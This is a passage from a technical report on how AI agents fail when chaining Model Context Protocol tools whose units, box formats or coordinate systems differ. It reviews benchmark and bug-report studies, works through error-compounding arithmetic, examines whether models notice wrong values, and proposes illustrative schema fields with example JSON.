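Some of the audited systems may have built such a memory themselves. If so, the audit's findings about memory, including undocumented retention in 55% of deployments, apply to those systems, not to MCP. The findings about box and mask formats don't depend on context objects, but the error makes it harder to know which software the validators tested.

Other versions of the audit don't resolve these conflicts. The NeurIPS conference lists two abstracts titled *Model Context Protocol for Vision Agents*. The first repeats the main figures but leaves out the full paper's promise to release the validators on GitHub. The second repeats the 78.0% and 24.6% figures and describes context objects as "lightweight external world models". Neither includes the 60% figure.

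### Failures in programs that operate screens

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* documents its counts much better. The researchers collected about 2,000 issue reports from 40 open-source applications in which an AI agent operates a graphical interface. They narrowed these to 208 candidates and confirmed 99 defects by examining developers' fixes or reproducing the failure. To reproduce open issues, they ran 62 tasks 20 times each. They then looked for each defect in the other 39 applications, and the cases they could reproduce brought the total to 335 failures. Three researchers labelled the failures independently and reached 95% initial agreement.

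Of the study's 11 categories, the parameter semantics error is the closest to a semantic mismatch. It occurs when an adapter changes the meaning of a schema-valid call. These errors appeared in 10 of the 40 applications, or 25%. Tool schema mismatches, in which software can't parse or recognise a call, appeared in 63%. In one case, a parser crashed on the coordinates `x=331 y=79` because it required a comma between them.

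Parameter errors were less common than the share of affected applications suggests. They made up 17 of the 335 failures (5%), an average of 1.7 in each of the 10 affected applications. Some of these errors were not mismatches between two tools. For example, one program sent a web page an unfilled placeholder instead of the CAPTCHA text, and another padded a short search query with irrelevant words.

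The 5% leaves out mismatches in other categories. Errors in locating a target on the screen, which include differences between components' coordinates, caused 39 failures. Incomplete information about the screen caused another 14, including the case in which a tool reported a fixed display size. Adding both categories to the 5% gives 70 of 335 failures, or 21%. This overcounts mismatches, because many of the added failures had nothing to do with conventions. In one, the agent missed a table column that it could have reached by scrolling.

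Both percentages depend on which failures people report. A crash produces an error message that a user can copy into an issue report, while a click that lands slightly off target may look like a poor decision by the model. In this study, 119 failures (36%) produced wrong behaviour without stopping the program. The search across applications also affects the totals, because researchers who look for 99 known mistakes will find more examples of those and not of others. The study doesn't report how many ordinary runs fail, so its figures are shares of known failures.

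### Failures on benchmark tasks

Benchmarks avoid some of this bias because they check every answer, including those that arrive without an error. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that experts had written for 36 real MCP servers. Nearly all the tasks (98.6%) need tools from at least two servers, and in most of them a later call uses the output of an earlier one. An automated system assigned one main cause to each of roughly 6,900 failures:

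| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopping too early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 15.1% |
| Combining results incorrectly | 12.0% |
| Not using any tool | 10.5% |
| Not recovering from an error | 10.3% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misreading a tool's response | 7.6% |
| Malformed parameters | 6.9% |
| Invented facts | 4.1% |
| Logical errors | 4.1% |
| Breaking a constraint | 1.7% |

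Bandi and colleagues classify 36.7% of the failures as tool-related and the other 63.3% as cognitive, which includes misread responses. They have no category for mismatched meanings between tools. If an agent passed cents to a tool that expects dollars, the failure might count as a misread response, an incorrect combination of results or a logical error. Those three causes make up 23.7% of failures, though most of those failures probably involved other mistakes.

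The scoring can hide mismatches. Each task lists facts the answer must contain, and an answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the available points. An answer to a task with four facts can therefore pass even if a unit error makes one of them wrong. The experts also ran each task successfully before including it, which may have excluded combinations of tools that don't work together.

*Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* tests whether the choice of tool explains most failures by giving five agents only the tools they needed for 427 MCP-Atlas tasks. The gains were modest, and many agents still failed to continue the workflow, write a suitable request or use the evidence they had. Mismatched meanings could contribute to the last two problems, but so could many kinds of poor reasoning.

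*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 101 tasks and included a category called semantic errors. The best models made these errors in 16% to 25% of tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini made them in more than 40%. Malformed calls were negligible for the best models, so stricter schemas would not have helped them much.

However, Yin and colleagues call any well-formed argument that doesn't fit the task a semantic error. Their examples include a search with the wrong scope and an incorrect identifier, and they often trace these errors to the model's reasoning between calls. An agent can search for hotels in the wrong city even when it and the search tool use the city's name for the same place. Semantic mismatches between tools would therefore be only part of the 16% to 25%.

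Sigdel and Baral use a similarly broad term, "semantic misuse", for schema-valid calls that don't help with the task, such as repeating a search that has already failed. They compared plain-language tool descriptions with JSON schemas containing the same information. Schemas reduced the average number of invalid calls per run from 5.39 to 3.72, but semantic misuse rose from 0.93 to 3.03.

This doesn't mean that schemas made the agent's decisions worse. Only a schema-valid call can count as semantic misuse, so a model that writes more valid calls has more opportunities to misuse them. Invalid calls, failed executions and semantic misuse together totaled 6.86 per run with the descriptions and 6.75 with the schemas. The model made almost as many bad calls with the schemas, but more of them were in the correct form. The model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5, had only half a billion parameters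 and solved no task with either format, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often capable agents fail.

### Bug reports from MCP servers

Two studies classify faults that developers reported in MCP servers. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 833 reports and assigned 147 of them (17.6%) to problems with data and schemas. One of the three subcategories covers values that satisfy the schema but break an assumption in the receiving code. In the paper's example, a language-model service returned `null` for its `content` field. The interface allowed this, but the receiving program expected a string and failed.

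Owotogbe and colleagues also surveyed 55 MCP server developers. Of these, 56% had encountered this kind of fault, and most of them considered it minor. The 56% counts developers who had ever seen the fault, so it is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs. The paper also says that respondents had encountered 20 of the 27 subcategories on average, but its results table implies about 12. Owotogbe and colleagues warn against treating their counts of reports as prevalence estimates, partly because they deliberately chose repositories with many reported faults.

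Taraghi and colleagues found fewer possible cases. They started with 3,282 bug reports, identified 407 as related to MCP, and assigned those 407 a total of 419 labels. Seven labels (1.7%) concern incompatible structures or formats in tools' responses, and some of those are ordinary schema violations, such as a wrong field name. Before labelling, however, they had set aside groups of reports that didn't seem specific to MCP, including 66 about data types and schemas and 60 about file formats and encodings. Those groups could also include semantic mismatches.

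A follow-up, *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), located verified fixes for 221 of the 407 issues. It points out that a server's advertised schema may not match its code. A call that conforms to the advertised schema can then fail even if both tools give every value the same meaning, so a failure after successful validation isn't necessarily a semantic mismatch.

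Bug reports about individual servers are also likely to miss mismatches between servers. If `order_total` correctly returns cents and `issue_refund` correctly processes dollars, neither tool has a bug on its own. The fault is in how they are combined, which is usually the responsibility of the client or the agent. Both studies deliberately cover only faults in servers, so a low count of mismatches in them is compatible with a much higher rate in use.

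### How errors compound

Even a modest rate per link can cause many long chains to fail. If each link has probability `p` of a mismatch, the links are independent and one mismatch is enough to spoil the result, then the probability that a chain of `n` links has no mismatch is

`(1 − p)^n`

With a 10% chance of a mismatch per link, four links succeed with probability 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Tiwari and colleagues report that vision workflows typically chain three to five tools, which means two to four links. The table also includes nine links for comparison:

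| Chance of a mismatch per link | Two links | Four links | Nine links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| 2% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 83.4% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 63.0% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 65.6% | 38.7% |
| 25% | 56.3% | 31.6% | 7.5% |

The 10% is assumed for the arithmetic, not measured. Independence is also unrealistic, because two tools that use different box formats will usually be mismatched on every call, so a particular chain may fail every time or never. The 65.6% is best understood as the share of successes across many different four-link chains, not the success rate of one chain run repeatedly.

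Mismatches also tend to cluster, because a developer who uses one convention throughout a server creates no mismatches within it. Suppose 10% of chains have a mismatch at every link and the other 90% have none. The average rate per link is 10%, but 90% of the chains succeed, whatever their length. Two mismatches can also cancel out. If one tool swaps the red and blue channels of a photograph by mistake and a later tool swaps them again, the final colours are correct.

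### What range the evidence supports

The same formula can be run backwards to get a rough ceiling from the benchmarks. In MCP-Atlas, the best model, Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of tasks, and the experts' solutions averaged 9.8 tool calls. If independent errors in individual calls had caused every failure, the error rate per call would be

`1 − 0.822^(1/9.8) ≈ 2.0%`

This figure includes every cause of failure, so failures from mismatches the model didn't correct must have been rarer. The same calculation gives about 9% for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which passed 40.2%.

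Plans in LiveMCP-101 averaged 5.4 calls, so semantic error rates of 16% to 25% per task correspond to about 3% to 5% per call. Mismatches between tools are again only part of those errors. These are rough averages that treat all calls alike, and a few incompatible pairs of tools could still fail every time. But on ordinary tasks with text and data, 10% per link would be too high an estimate of the mismatch rate for the best models in either benchmark.

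The rates in the vision case studies are much higher, at about 15% for FHIR-MCP and 28% for SUMO and YOLOv5. Higher rates are plausible because boxes, masks and scans depend on more unstated conventions than most text does. But two hand-picked systems whose failures have uncertain causes aren't enough to establish a typical rate for vision tools.

The share of failures that mismatches cause is also uncertain. Among the screen-operating applications, it is 5% using the narrow category and 21% using the generous count. The broadest relevant categories reach 17.6% in the fault reports of Owotogbe and colleagues and 23.7% in MCP-Atlas, while the narrowest count, from Taraghi and colleagues, is 1.7%. Outside vision, a reasonable range is therefore about 2% to a quarter of recorded failures. The true share could be below 2%, since even the narrow categories include other faults. It could also exceed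 a quarter in everyday use, where nobody checks most answers and silent errors may go unrecorded.

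## Whether language models supply the missing meaning

The main objection to adding new fields to schemas is that a mismatch between two tools does no harm if the model detects it and converts the value. A JSON Schema validator ignores descriptions, but a language model reads them, along with field names, earlier results and the user's request. If `order_total` describes its amount as "in cents" and `issue_refund` takes "US dollars", a capable model can divide by 100 without further help. It can also infer that an umbrella is unlikely to cost $4,200. On this view, developers only need to write good descriptions, which every model can already use. Anthropic's engineering advice to tool developers also recommends wording descriptions and specifications as carefully as prompts.

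The objection combines two claims. The first is that the model can infer what a value means from the text in its context, and the second is that it will in any case detect when a value is wrong for the task. These claims need separate evidence, because a model could interpret documentation well and still accept whatever a tool returns.

### What a model can infer

When `order_total` returns 4200 for a $42 order, what a careful model can do about the refund depends on what it has read:

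| Information in the model's context | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Both descriptions state the unit | Divide by 100 |
| Only `issue_refund` states its unit | Guess that 4200 is in cents, or check the price elsewhere |
| Neither states a unit, but the user mentions paying $42 | Work out that `order_total` uses cents, then guess the unit of `issue_refund` |
| Neither states a unit, and nothing else indicates the price | Guess, ask the user or look for another source |

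A more capable model isn't necessarily more accurate in the last case, because neither a model nor a validator can distinguish a shop that counts in cents from one that counts in dollars if the text is identical. A model can request clarification or call another tool, which a validator can't, but it will do so only if it detects that the unit may be unclear.

The first claim therefore depends heavily on what developers write.

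### What tool descriptions contain

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. Organisations such as GitHub and PayPal maintain 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintains the rest. Three small language models from different companies scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components: purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, parameters, length and completeness, and examples. An average below 3 on any component counted as a defect. By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect, and 56% didn't state the tool's purpose clearly.

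The standard is strict. `airbnb_search` was classed as defective because its three scores for purpose, 3, 2 and 3, averaged 2.7. A description could also fail for lacking good examples, although Hasan and colleagues found that leaving examples out did not measurably reduce agents' performance. The 97.1% is therefore not the share of tools with unclear units or formats. The defect closest to that problem, poorly explained parameters, was common.

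The standard is lenient about outputs, however. To compose tools, a model has to interpret the first tool's output correctly, but none of the six components is devoted to return values. A description can earn a passing 3 for purpose without giving any details of the output.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, used GPT-4o-mini to compare tool descriptions with the underlying code across 10,831 MCP servers. They found 3,093 cases with no description of the return values and 3,449 in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning. If each case is a separate server, as the paper's percentages imply, these are 29% and 32% of the servers.

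These counts are rough because they rely on one small model's judgement, but if they are even approximately right, they are a serious problem for the objection. A model can still treat the unit as uncertain when a description is missing, whereas a false description will mislead a model that follows it closely. Wang and colleagues measured only which tool a model chose, not how often a false description leads to a wrong argument.

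### How much better descriptions help

Hasan and colleagues also tested whether fuller descriptions improve results. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks in six domains. They ran the tools and used the logs to supply realistic examples and limitations. GPT-4.1, GLM-4.5 and two versions of Qwen3 then attempted the tasks.

Task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the median number of steps rose by 67.46%. Performance fell in 16.67% of cases, where a case appears to be one model in one domain.

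The comparison is weaker than it appears from these figures. For three of the models, Hasan and colleagues reused the benchmark's published results for the original descriptions but replaced the web-search server for their own runs, so some of the difference could come from these changes. They ran both conditions themselves only for Qwen3-Next-80B, and they left out the parameter explanations because the model's context window was short. The best-controlled comparison therefore omits the component where a developer would normally state a unit or a date format.

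They illustrate the value of that component with a share-price lookup tool. Its original description mentions a start and an end but doesn't name those arguments or give a date format. Asked about events "around last March", the agent uses the tool's `period` setting instead and downloads several years of prices. A revised description names `start_date` and `end_date` and specifies `yyyy-mm-dd`, and the agent then requests only the dates it needs. In this example, the unclear format leads to unnecessary data rather than a wrong answer, because the agent avoids the arguments it doesn't understand.

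### How well models use accurate descriptions

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best support for the objection. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent must find by searching. In some runs, the software withholds a tool that the agent needs and offers substitutes. One kind of substitute has a related but different function, such as `get_order_status` in place of `get_refund_status`. Among the four models studied closely, these misleading tools made up at most 3% of the substitutes each model called, and GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B never called one.

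The benchmark also contains unreliable tools whose descriptions warn that the output may be irrelevant, outdated or wrong. In ordinary runs, GPT-5.4 tried to use a value from one of these tools in 1.9% of its calls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 0.3%. Strong models thus seem to follow clear descriptions, at least of what a tool does or whether to trust it.

Reading the rules for an individual argument may be harder. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which an agent can rehearse tool calls before making them for real. Ordinary code first checks each call's form. A second language model then reads the tool's schema, the user's task and the proposed arguments, and judges whether each value makes sense. For example, `get_stock_price` accepts any string, but its description asks for a ticker symbol. "Apple Inc." passes the type check, but the second model should reject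 it because the ticker is AAPL.

Gecko caught every error of form and accepted every correct argument. It caught 71% of the errors of meaning with GPT-4o as the helper model, 69% with GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen2.5-7B. Newer models may well do better, but these missed about three in ten errors of meaning even on a benchmark of simple single calls, where they could read both the schema and the user's task.

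Even a perfect reader in the helper's position could miss the refund error. It would see the description of `issue_refund` and an amount of 4200, and a refund of $4,200 is legitimate. The word "cents" is in the description of `order_total`, which the helper doesn't receive. The helper could detect the mistake only if the user's request mentioned the price. The model that plans the calls is better placed to catch it, because it normally has both descriptions in its context.

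### Whether models notice a wrong value

The experiments on whether models notice errors deliberately introduce wrong values: a tool returns something false, or software changes what the model asked for. These experiments don't test conflicting conventions like those in the refund example, where both tools work correctly.

This difference could make a unit conflict easier or harder to handle. It is easier if the two tool descriptions include units, because the model then has the evidence in its context. It is harder in that calling `order_total` again returns the same 4200, whereas an agent that distrusts a planted error can often fix it by calling the tool again. The rates below therefore measure how readily a model questions a plausible, schema-valid result, and are not rates for unit or coordinate conflicts. They are still relevant because a model must also question such results to catch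 a conflict that isn't evident from the descriptions.

A direct test would give the agent two working tools with different conventions and vary only whether the tool descriptions state them. Results with stated conventions would be evidence about the first claim, and results with unstated conventions would be evidence about the second.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, ran a carefully controlled experiment with planted values. They used nine e-commerce workflows from a company's internal platform, for jobs such as recommending products and summarising live sales broadcasts. They built each test in four steps:

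1. They recorded a correct run and picked a value that later steps depended on.
2. They cut the record off at that value and made three versions. One kept the correct value, another replaced it with a plausible wrong one, and the third replaced it with an obvious failure, such as an error message.
3. They gave a model the user's question and the record, and let it continue for up to 25 steps.
4. Another model, GLM-5, judged whether the final answer solved the user's task.

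This produced 167 matched units and 501 test cases. The original tool still returned the correct value, so an agent could recover by repeating the recorded call. The ten models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and several open-weight models, the smallest with 35 billion parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

| Version of the value | Success rate, lowest to highest model | Noticed the problem |
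|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72% to 83% | – |
| Silently wrong | 28% to 40% | 21% to 34% |
| Obvious failure | 51% to 56% | 47% to 59% |

An agent counted as noticing only if its reasoning mentioned an anomaly and the agent then acted on it. An agent that had doubts but carried on would not count, so the figures may understate how often models suspected a problem.

Part of the drop in success reflects the extra work of recovering a value. The obvious failures required the same work, so they are a useful comparison. Success was on average 21 percentage points lower with silent errors than with obvious failures, and the gap varied by model from 9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 27 points for Qwen3.5-122B.

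In one case, the experiment changed the category of an article in a user's reading history from "Finance / Stocks" to "Pet / Cat". The task was to choose between the finance and pet domains. GLM-5.2 chose pets, even though the task mentioned the user's interest in business news and ways to earn money with AI. The model then looked at the user's videos, found none about finance or pets, and treated the lack of finance videos as confirmation. It then recommended keywords for cat food and litter.

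Noticing the problem did not guarantee a correct answer. Agents called the original tool again in only 147 of the runs with silent errors, about 9%. They got the correct value in 87 of those runs and something that matched neither the correct nor the planted value in the other 60. Among agents that noticed a problem, 66% succeeded if they called the tool again and 39% if they didn't.

Some agents recovered the right value and then discarded it. Qwen3.6-35B received start and end times that were 140 seconds too late, called the tool again and got the correct ones. When a later tool returned no data on the stages of the broadcast, the model assumed the opening stage had lasted ten minutes and answered about the wrong viewer comment.

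### Which wrong values were hardest to handle

Zhang and colleagues planted six kinds of error. The rates in this table are for all ten models together:

| Planted change | Units | Noticed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category became broader or narrower | 17 | 10% | 14% |
| A category became another at the same level | 20 | 12% | 20% |
| A number moved to a neighbouring plausible range | 32 | 34% | 22% |
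| A phrase became a similar one with a different business meaning | 40 | 23% | 31% |
| An attribute of a person or thing changed | 35 | 27% | 48% |
| A person or thing became a similar one | 23 | 26% | 51% |

The category errors most resemble a mismatch of role. For example, when the ChIP-Atlas database files the protein phospho-SMAD3 under SMAD3, it replaces a narrow category with a broader one. In RITE, models noticed this kind of change least often and were least likely to recover from it, but only 17 units tested it, all from e-commerce.

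Models detected the numerical errors most often, but still succeeded in only 22% of those tests. The planted numbers also differ from most unit errors. Confusing cents with dollars, for example, changes an amount by a factor of 100, which may be easier to spot than a small shift. Other convention errors stay within a plausible range. For example, screenshot coordinates on Claude's two resolution tiers differ by a factor of 1.32.

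Some planted errors were harmless. For instance, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds both exceed a 60-second threshold, so they lead to the same action. According to a judge model, the wrong value would change the business result in 146 of the 167 units. On those units, models kept 40.8% of their normal success rate, nearly the same as the 41.6% across all units.

The success rates depend more on how strict the judge was. Six human reviewers checked a sample of 100 runs, three to each run. By majority vote, they considered 89 solved, while GLM-5 accepted 69. The reviewers rejected only 11 runs, so they must have accepted at least 26 of the 37 runs with silent errors, or 70%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reviewers sometimes accepted answers that were broadly responsive but incomplete or poorly supported.

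The sample may not be typical either. GLM-5 accepted 69 of these runs, when about 53 would be expected based on the published success rates. The exact size of the drop in success is therefore uncertain, although GLM-5 applied the same standard to all three versions. The evidence for the low rate of noticing is stronger, because the automatic labels for noticing agreed with the human majority in 87 of the 100 runs.

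### How wrong values spread through a task

An error can also enter between the model and the tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one argument in an agent's first call after the model had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The tool accepted the new value and returned a result for it. Adapters in some screen-operating programs cause the same kind of error. The model can't reject the changed argument, but it may notice that the result doesn't match the request.

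Gurram ran the same tasks with and without the change, using seven older models and simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records:

| Pairs of runs | Wrong answers without the change | Wrong answers with the change |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| 376 in which the changed run made at least one call and no call failed validation | 26.3% | 71.0% |

The second row shows a larger effect because a changed argument can't cause a wrong answer if the call never runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash, for example, gave wrong answers about 95% of the time with or without the change. Its tool calls rarely ran because it tended to write the call and a final answer together, which ended the task first. But Gurram selected the 376 pairs by what happened in the changed runs, so their 44.7-point increase is a less reliable estimate of the change's causal effect than the 22-point increase across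 all pairs.

In 286 pairs, the change turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The prompt listed the tools without their parameter schemas, which made tool use harder than it usually is in MCP and helps explain why the error rate was high even without the change.

Gurram also had a panel of three language models score the same answers. By the panel's scores, the change raised the error rate by 2.5 points instead of 22. The panel compared each answer with a reference text such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't include the correct temperature. A second model can't reliably check an agent's work if it lacks the information needed to detect the error.

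PlanBench-XL tests newer models. Besides the misleading tools, its substitutes include tools that fail with an error message and tools that silently return a useless value. Of the three kinds, silent failures reduced accuracy the most in every model compared. Agents passed the returned value on to another tool after 42.2% of silent failures (55.9% for GPT-5.4), but they never passed on an error message.

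Some of these values should have looked suspicious. In the paper's example, the tool for checking a refund returns `refund_status=tuna`. Agents may have less reason to question odd values in an artificial shop than in a real one. Even so, models that almost always rejected tools with the wrong description often reused bad values from tools whose descriptions looked right.

### Whether a prompt to check is enough

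If models rarely question results by default, a developer could tell them to. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a State Checker, an added step before the agent uses a tool's result, in which the model treats the result as potentially unreliable and considers whether to verify it. They ran it on 81 units with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2.

All three models noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often. GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeat calls. Success improved much less, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. The test also favoured checking this way, because a repeat call could return the correct value.

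Encouraging an agent to keep trying had a similarly small effect in PlanBench-XL. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the software prompted it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than five percentage points. A real deployment couldn't do this, because it would need a way to detect that the answer was wrong.

Advice can also lower an agent's success rate. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared specific recovery advice with a neutral reminder after tool failures, most of which produced explicit errors. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.33 points. The differences for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 were 0.00 and +1.06 points, but both results are inconclusive because some runs are missing. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, it hit a temporary rate limit, stopped calling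 tools, and reported that the task was incomplete. The advice included an instruction to do this if any step remained blocked, which may be why it gave up.

A later version combined revised advice with information about which operations had run. On six related tasks, agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 after neutral feedback. The design doesn't separate the effect of the information from that of the advice.

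A general instruction to be careful may also fail to resolve a unit conflict. An agent that doubts the refund amount may call `order_total` again, get 4200 again and treat the repeated result as confirmation. To correct the refund, it needs to know which unit each tool uses.

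## Schema fields that declare role, modality and coordinates

Developers can state the units of `order_total` and `issue_refund` in prose, but a client can't reliably compare two prose descriptions. A more direct remedy is to put the missing facts in fields that software can compare. Tiwari and colleagues propose adding three such fields to tool schemas: `semantic_role`, `modality` and `coordinate_system`.

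The proposal specifies little beyond the field names. It gives three example labels for roles, `object_mask`, `saliency_map` and `scene_graph`, but no values for modality or coordinates. The labels also mix role with data structure. An object mask and a saliency map can have the same form and differ only in role, whereas a scene graph, which lists objects and the relations between them, is a different data structure. The proposal leaves open which parts of a coordinate system a developer should declare and what a client should do when two declarations differ.

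Tiwari and colleagues prototyped their extensions in a controlled testbed and did not compare them with alternatives. They report how many existing servers their validators flagged, but no experiment comparing agents on the same tasks with and without the new fields. It is therefore unknown whether the fields reduce failures.

### An illustrative detector and cropper

The two definitions below show one way to fill in the proposal. They are an illustration and not part of MCP. Apart from the three proposed field names, all the new labels are invented. The detector comes first:

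```json
{
  "name": "find_object",
  "description": "Find an object in a photograph",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "image": {
        "type": "string", "pattern": "^img_[0-9]+$",
        "modality": { "kind": "colour_image", "encoding": "stored_image_id" }
      },
      "label": { "type": "string", "description": "What to look for" }
    },
    "required": ["image", "label"]
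  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "box": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
        "minItems": 4, "maxItems": 4,
        "semantic_role": {
          "vocabulary": "example-vision/1",
          "provides": ["image_region", "encloses_visible_object"]
        },
        "modality": { "kind": "box_2d", "encoding": "json_array" },
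        "coordinate_system": {
          "origin": "top_left",
          "x_axis": "right", "y_axis": "down",
          "unit": "pixel",
          "box_format": ["x_min", "y_min", "x_max", "y_max"],
          "reference_image": "frame"
        }
      },
      "frame": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "image": { "type": "string" },
          "width": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
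          "height": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
        },
        "required": ["image", "width", "height"]
      },
      "score": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1 }
    },
    "required": ["box", "frame", "score"]
  }
}
```

The cropper uses a different box format:

```json
{
  "name": "crop_image",
  "description": "Cut a rectangle out of a photograph",
  "inputSchema": {
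    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "image": {
        "type": "string", "pattern": "^img_[0-9]+$",
        "modality": { "kind": "colour_image", "encoding": "stored_image_id" }
      },
      "box": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0 },
        "minItems": 4, "maxItems": 4,
        "semantic_role": {
          "vocabulary": "example-vision/1",
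          "requires": ["image_region"]
        },
        "modality": { "kind": "box_2d", "encoding": "json_array" },
        "coordinate_system": {
          "origin": "top_left",
          "x_axis": "right", "y_axis": "down",
          "unit": "pixel",
          "box_format": ["x_min", "y_min", "width", "height"],
          "reference_image": "image"
        }
      }
    },
    "required": ["image", "box"]
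  }
}
```

In both tools, `reference_image` names a neighbouring field. For the cropper this is `image`, the stored photograph at full size. For the detector it is `frame`, which gives the size of the copy that the detector worked on. Suppose the stored photograph, `img_5077`, measures 1920×1080 pixels and the detector shrinks it to 1456×819. It then returns:

```json
{
  "box": [364, 164, 728, 655],
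  "frame": { "image": "img_5077", "width": 1456, "height": 819 },
  "score": 0.94
}
```

### What each field must contain

The schema includes the `frame` object because a client needs the size of the reference image as well as the coordinate system. A client that knew only the two box formats would convert the array to `[364, 164, 364, 491]` and crop there. If it also knows the size of the copy, it can multiply each coordinate by 1920/1456 (about 1.32), round to whole pixels, and then convert the format, which gives `[480, 216, 480, 648]`. The two rectangles have an intersection over union of only 0.29, even though every declaration used in the first conversion was true.

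A developer can't write the size into the schema as a fixed value because it changes from one photograph to the next. The schema can only name the output field that holds the size. So this proposal requires developers to change what some tools return, as well as how they describe it.

Width and height are enough only if the copy shows the whole photograph and the dimensions exclude any padding. A crop also needs an offset. Suppose the agent runs the detector again on the cropped picture of the dog and finds the dog's face at `[50, 40, 150, 140]`. Its position in the original photograph is `[530, 256, 630, 356]`, because the crop begins 480 pixels from the left and 216 from the top. A fuller `frame` would record which part of the original the copy covers.

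The other two fields also need more than a single word:

| Field | Too little | Enough to be useful |
|---|---|---|
| `semantic_role` | `mask` | What an output guarantees or an input needs, such as "covers the whole object" or "includes the shadow", and the vocabulary that defines those terms |
| `modality` | `image` | The kind of data, what its values measure, their unit and range, the channel order if there is one, and the encoding |
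| `coordinate_system` | `pixels` | Origin, axis directions, unit, box format, and the reference image with its size |

The example expresses roles as guarantees and needs because requiring labels to match exactly would reject a good composition. The detector's box and the cropper's box have different roles, but the cropper needs only some region of the image, which the detector provides.

### How a client would match two tools

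With these declarations, a client can check a composition before it runs the second tool:

1. It identifies the output field that the argument comes from. If the agent writes code, `found["box"]` makes this clear. If the model copies four numbers into a new call, nothing records their source, so the client would have to let the model pass a reference to the earlier result instead.
2. It compares the roles. They match if the output provides everything that the input requires.
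3. It compares the modality and encoding, and then each part of the coordinate system.
4. Where the declarations are equal, the value passes unchanged. For coordinates, the reference images must also be the same size and show the same area.
5. Where they differ in a known way, the client calls an adapter, provided it has everything the adapter needs. Here that includes the size of the stored photograph, which the application can look up.
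6. Where a necessary declaration is missing, or no adapter can reconcile the difference, the client stops the chain and reports the reason.
7. After any conversion, it validates the new value against the second tool's input schema.

The table applies the rule to several cases:

| First tool's output | Second tool's input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners, full photograph | Two corners, full photograph | Pass unchanged |
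| Two corners, 1456×819 copy | Corner and size, full photograph | Rescale, then convert the format |
| Two corners, copy of unknown size | Corner and size, full photograph | Stop and ask for the size |
| Object mask as a PNG file | Object mask as run lengths | Convert the encoding |
| Saliency mask | Mask of a named object | Stop, since no adapter can tell which pixels belong to the object |

Stopping doesn't have to end the task, because the client can tell the model which fact is missing. The model can then look it up, choose another tool or ask the user.

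A strict version of the rule would be hard to use at first. Tiwari and colleagues found undeclared coordinate conventions on 87% of the servers in their audit. If the other 13% declare theirs and agents pair tools at random, both tools declare their conventions in only 0.13², or 1.7%, of pairs. Even if half of all tools did, the share would be only 25%. A client that blocked the rest would stop many chains that work today because both tools happen to share a convention or the model converts the values. A client developer could block undeclared compositions only where mistakes are serious, such as in refunds or medical measurements, and let the others through with a warning.

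### What can carry the fields today

Both illustrative schemas are already valid under the current MCP revision, because ordinary validators ignore unknown keywords. They still need a client that reads those keywords and applies the matching rule.

MCP also lets developers attach metadata to a tool in a field called `_meta`, under keys that include the developer's own domain name. In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends this field for trying out an idea before proposing it as a standard. Off-the-shelf clients won't read keys they don't recognise, so `_meta` suits an organisation that runs both the servers and the client. Such an organisation can also most easily avoid semantic ambiguity by settling on one convention.

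A third option is to put the declaration in the data. `find_object` could return `"box_format": "corners"`, and `crop_image` could accept only `"box_format": "corner_and_size"`. An ordinary validator would then reject a box in the wrong format. But a language model that writes the call can also write the label. In Caldeira's bank-transfer demonstration, the agent repaired a rejected call by adding the field named in the error message. An agent could similarly get the crop call accepted by changing the label to the one the cropper expects and leaving the four numbers unchanged. The declaration protects the composition only if software, rather than the model, copies it from the first tool's result.

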